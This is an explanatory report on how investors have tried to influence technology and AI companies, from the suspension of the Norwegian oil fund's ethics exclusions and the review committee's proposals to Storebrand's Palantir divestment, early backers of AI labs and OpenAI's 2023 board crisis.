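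Until November 2025, the Council on Ethics, an independent body with five members and nine staff, investigated companies and recommended which to exclude. Norges Bank then decided whether to exclude each one, and published its decision and the council's reasons. The council examined 363 companies in 2025 and recommended excluding 17.

Norges Bank sold $2.4 billion of shares in Caterpillar, the American manufacturer, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. Caterpillar had supplied the US authorities with bulldozers that were modified for military use and then used to destroy Palestinian property, which Norway's Council on Ethics considered unlawful. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and a Republican senator suggested retaliatory tariffs.

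Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, thought the same reasoning could reach much larger companies. Bloomberg Law's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that he feared Caterpillar would become a "template". If supplying an army with bulldozers counts as contributing to what it does with them, supplying it with cloud services might too. A UN special rapporteur had already accused Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon of giving nearly the whole Israeli government access to their cloud and AI technology. The council had also written that it was investigating several technology companies. IPE, a pensions magazine, reported an October speech in which Stoltenberg said a fund that couldn't own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund.

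### How much Norway might have had to sell

Published figures for the holdings at risk range from about $50 billion to $230 billion, mostly because they count different companies. The smallest figure covers only Microsoft, of which the fund owned 1.35 percent.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $50 billion | Microsoft, end of June 2025 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
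| $103 billion | Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, end of June 2025 | GlobalCapital |
| About 10 percent of the whole fund | Its six largest shareholdings, all technology companies, end of June 2025 | IPE |
| More than 15 percent of its shares | The seven biggest US technology companies, November 2025 | The Irish Times |
| Up to $230 billion | Technology holdings that politicians feared losing, November 2025 | Bloomberg Law |

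The last two figures are consistent, since the fund keeps about 70 percent of its money in shares and 15 percent of that is about $220 billion. The $230 billion therefore probably covers roughly seven companies, while the three that the UN rapporteur named made up less than half of it.

Selling all three would barely have affected their finances. Suppose an investor with 1.35 percent of all wealth sold its shares in companies worth 13 percent of the market, and those shares had a correlation of 0.8 with other shares. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a rise in the companies' cost of capital of about 0.4 basis points. The fund's judgment of the companies would have mattered more, since hundreds of other investors use its decisions as a guide. Stoltenberg seems to agree. He told the Reuters reporter Fouche that divesting also means publishing a reason, and that good reasoning can strengthen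 a divestment's impact.

### Parliament suspends the rule

Parliament voted for the suspension on November 4, 2025. The Labour government lacked a majority and relied on conservative votes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025). Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, objected that a big enough company could now do whatever it wanted.

The interim rules replaced exclusion with engagement. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the Council on Ethics tells Norges Bank which companies concern it, and the bank follows up by talking to them and voting its shares. The bank can still sell shares under its ordinary investment mandate, but it can't formally exclude a company. The council keeps its old threshold for raising a case, according to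 its *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, but no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it has raised a case about Microsoft.

They can see how the fund votes. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2025, a month after losing the power to exclude the company, the fund supported the request for a report on data operations in human rights hotspots. It opposed the request on human rights due diligence, which sought information about the kind of customer that had caused the dispute.

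Cecilie Hellestveit, a specialist in the law of war, resigned from the council in protest. In Bloomberg Law's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), she says the decision "had no root in reality" because the technology holdings were never at risk. The council's record partly supports her. In 2024 and 2025 it checked whether companies in the fund sold weapons used in Gaza and recommended no exclusions on those grounds. It also did not exclude companies simply for being on the UN's list of businesses linked to the settlements, because it required a close and continuing connection. Microsoft had cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry in September, which would have weakened any case for excluding it.

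But "never at risk" is too strong, because Caterpillar's connection to the demolitions was also indirect and the council still recommended excluding it. Stoltenberg was right that a recommendation was possible, though he exaggerated when he spoke of an independent body deciding to withdraw, since Norges Bank had the final say. He could have waited for a recommendation and defended a refusal to follow it. Changing the rules first spared the government from explaining why a particular company should stay.

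The fund had earlier sold its Walmart shares, in 2006, over labour and human rights abuses, and it reinvested in 2019. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* (2025) credits long engagement for the reforms that led the fund to reinvest, although Walmart also faced pressure from unions and lawsuits in those years. Walmart also made up a much smaller share of the world's stock markets than Microsoft does now.

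### The review commission's proposals

The review committee, chaired by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on October 15, 2026. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the main change is that when the council finds a risk of serious wrongdoing, Norges Bank should normally try to influence the company first and exclude it only if that fails. The council would assess the risk but no longer recommend what to do about it. The bank would still publish its exclusions and the reasons for them, but *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) adds that the council's advice would stay private. If the bank kept a company despite the council's concerns, the public would probably never find out.

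Three other proposals bear directly on AI companies. The committee wants the bank to consider whether an exclusion would leave the fund broad and diversified, and whether it might provoke a foreign government. It also suggests that selling generic products shouldn't normally lead to exclusion when a customer uses them for serious wrongs. Schjerva (2026) argues in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that these changes could make the technology giants "too big to exclude", because a company's weight in the index would become a reason to keep it. The committee set no size threshold for this consideration, so the bank would have a lot of discretion.

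The committee's concern for diversification is reasonable. An index fund that sells a tenth of its value takes a large financial risk with other people's pensions and public services. But the companies with the most influence over AI are also the hardest to exclude. The generic-products proposal may matter even more, since cloud storage and general-purpose AI models are very generic products. A company could still be excluded for building an army a targeting system, but probably not for renting that army its ordinary models.

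Reactions mostly followed party lines, and most of the argument concerned a separate proposal to let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. According to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), the Greens and the Socialist Left attacked the report, the Progress Party welcomed the nuclear proposal, and the Conservatives called the report a good starting point. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre promised a consultation, followed by a government proposal. Parliament will then decide, and the interim rules apply until it does. Stoltenberg has also told LO, the Norwegian trade union confederation, that the new framework will rest on UN and OECD standards for responsible business (LO, 2026). Under those standards, companies should examine how customers use what they sell, which is in tension with a general exception for generic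 products.

Martin Sandbu, now a Financial Times commentator, has written an account of shareholders' delegated responsibility that bears on the moral case for selling. Tollersrud quotes his warning that weakening the council invites domestic and foreign interests to put more pressure on Norway. The episode gave such interests some encouragement, since American officials had complained about one exclusion and parliament suspended all exclusions within three months.

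None of the fund's criteria mentions catastrophic risk from AI. The closest is a provision for other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms, under which the council has looked at animal welfare. A campaigner would have to persuade the council that building a dangerous system violates such a norm even before the system harms anyone. That might be possible if a company had ignored its own failed safety tests, but it seems very unlikely if the company was merely developing AI faster than the campaigner thought wise.

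### Selling over particular uses of AI

Smaller investors have been more willing to sell. In October 2024 Storebrand, a private Norwegian asset manager, disclosed that it had sold about $24 million of shares in Palantir, whose software helps armies and police analyse data. Storebrand feared that it would be involved in violations of international law through Palantir's work for Israel, including AI-based tools for predictive policing in the Palestinian territories. It had asked Palantir for information and received no answer. Earlier that year it had sold its shares in IBM over a biometric database for the Israeli authorities.

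Storebrand's stake was about 0.02 percent of Palantir, and nothing suggests that Palantir changed its conduct. The shares had roughly quadrupled by the end of 2025, so selling cost Storebrand's clients about $70 million in missed gains, but they stopped profiting from contracts that Storebrand considered wrong. Selling is harder for the at least 182 pension funds linked to companies whose AI has military uses, because they mostly hold these companies through private funds, which can lock investors in for ten years.

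In each of these cases, the customer was known, the victims were identifiable and the product had a fairly specific purpose, which helped the investors decide to sell. The oil fund had excluded Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance company, in 2022 because its customers included governments accused of serious abuses. Because Cognyte specializes in surveillance software, it couldn't plausibly describe its product as generic.

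### The argument about selling over catastrophic risk

No large institution appears to have publicly sold its shares in an AI developer because it feared a catastrophe. People have mostly debated doing so on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, websites where readers discuss existential risk and their own investments. Sceptics there argue that another investor will buy the shares. Supporters answer that people who expect to get rich from AI will find it harder to conclude that its development should slow down. That risk of bias is a good reason for anyone who advises governments on AI to sell, even if the sale has little effect on the companies.

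The economist Brigitte Roth Tran, in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, shows that a charity may do better by investing in the companies whose activities it opposes, because it will have more money when those companies are doing more damage. Forum writers call this mission hedging and have applied it to AI. Suppose a foundation that funds safety research holds $10 million of AI shares, which will triple if AI advances quickly and halve if it stalls. It will have $30 million if the research is urgent and only $5 million if it isn't.

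The argument is sound only if the money arrives in time to be useful. If AI advances so fast that the shares triple a few months before a disaster, the foundation may not have time to hire anyone. It would also have to sell shares that were still rising and spend the proceeds, which investors find difficult. The pension trustees can't use the argument, because their gains belong to their members and can't go to safety research.

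### Private talks with companies

Most engagement happens in private letters and meetings, but some investors publish what they ask for. In 2023 the manager of Norway's oil fund told companies it expected boards to take responsibility for AI, be open about how they use it and manage its risks. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, has brought together investors with several trillion dollars to ask technology companies for ethical AI principles. By 2023, about a quarter of the 200 companies it assessed had published some.

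The requests concern oversight and disclosure, which companies can supply fairly easily, and disclosure has grown fast. The accounting firm EY found in 2025 that 40 percent of the Fortune 100 companies it examined had made a board committee responsible for AI, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Investors probably deserve only part of the credit, because over the same year AI became important to nearly every large company and lawyers were advising boards to show that they were paying attention. Investors can also learn very little from a committee's existence about whether it would ever delay a product.

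Some investors are interested in going further. In 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, held six roundtables with 62 investors and conducted 60 interviews for a study of what investors could do about AI. Such research can show which requests investors consider realistic and what stops them from making those requests, but not how companies would respond. Investors who agree to take part are also probably more interested in AI governance than most.

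An investor who asks an AI developer whether it tested a model thoroughly usually has to accept the developer's answer. A company could tell a large shareholder more in confidence than it tells the public, but the shareholder can't legally trade on confidential information that would move the share price. Trustees who want to remain free to sell may therefore prefer not to receive it.

### Backers who hoped to steer the laboratories

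Investors who fund a start-up early have the best access. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, put money into DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. He thinks AI could destroy humanity, but has said he invested mainly so that he could raise safety concerns with the people building it and take up room that would otherwise go to investors who cared less about safety.

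The second reason depends on whether another investor would have supplied the money anyway. If so, Tallinn's investment didn't speed up the company, and it replaced an indifferent investor with a concerned one, which helps only if the concerned investor can influence anything. If not, his money helped a new competitor enter the race. Tallinn has come to doubt this approach. He said that a safety-focused company like Anthropic was welcome but also meant proliferation, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

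Investors can quickly lose their influence over an AI company when it is sold. Elon Musk said he invested early in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than for the returns, but he and the other outside shareholders lost their stakes when Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's founders persuaded Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on it.

Anthropic's later history suggests that companies listen to the investors they will need next. In 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers, on national security grounds, for the shares in it that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling. In July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a leaked memo that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf states because staying at the front of the field was very hard without it. He acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give such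 investors soft power, even without votes or board seats. By then the company was raising billions of dollars at a time, compared with $124 million in the 2021 round that Tallinn led.

### How OpenAI's investors helped to bring Sam Altman back

On November 17, 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of this only minutes before the public did. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on the board, and OpenAI had warned its investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

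OpenAI's investors could still press the board. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and others lobbied for Altman's return, and some investors looked into suing. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

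Employees probably mattered more than investors, since their departure would have left the directors running a company with almost no staff. But the two influences are hard to separate, because Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable and the share sale gave the staff a financial reason to want Altman back. A later review by a law firm found that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode isn't a simple case of investors overruling caution. It does suggest that a board set up to put its mission ahead of profit can have trouble enforcing a decision that threatens both its funders and its staff. Tallinn responded that the world shouldn't rely on voluntary governance arrangements like OpenAI's to work as intended.

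OpenAI's investors then wrote their demands into contracts. Those who joined a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a $40 billion round that would shrink by as much as half if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, removing the caps on what investors could earn, though the attorneys general of California and Delaware had insisted that the non-profit keep control.

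This is the clearest case of investors changing how an AI developer is organised. They did it in the primary market, with a specific demand, a deadline and a financial penalty. An investor who cared about safety could use the same contract terms, for example by releasing the second half of its money only after an outside audit. SoftBank could insist because few others were offering tens of billions of dollars, whereas a developer that dislikes a smaller investor's condition can raise the money from someone else.

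### Investors who want more AI, sooner

AI companies hear from far more shareholders about profits than about safety, and what those shareholders want changes with the market. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had fallen by about two thirds in a year, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter urging Meta to cut staff by a fifth and capital spending by at least $5 billion. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. The hedge fund TCI wrote a similar letter to Alphabet that November, and Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs the following January. Neither firm could have outvoted the founders, who were probably planning cuts already. But a low share price gave the founders their own reason to listen, because their companies pay staff in stock.

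More recent campaigns have asked for the opposite. Starboard Value, an activist hedge fund, bought a stake in the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms in 2024 and pressed it to turn its sites into data centres for AI. In early 2026 it complained publicly that Riot was moving too slowly. Around the same time Palliser Capital, a British activist investor, urged the Japanese toilet maker Toto to expand its little-known business in ceramic parts used to make memory chips, which were scarce because of the AI boom. Apple shareholders sued the company in 2025, claiming it had misled them about how soon an AI version of its assistant Siri would be ready.

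These campaigners have advantages that the trustees lack. Other shareholders will gain if the campaign works, so the campaigners don't have to persuade anyone to make a sacrifice, and they can soon tell from the share price whether the market agrees with them. They can also offer the board a plan that the company's executives may already favour. Their pressure affects safety indirectly. A shareholder who sues over a late product doesn't ask the company to skip its tests, but the lawsuit gives executives another reason not to announce the next delay.
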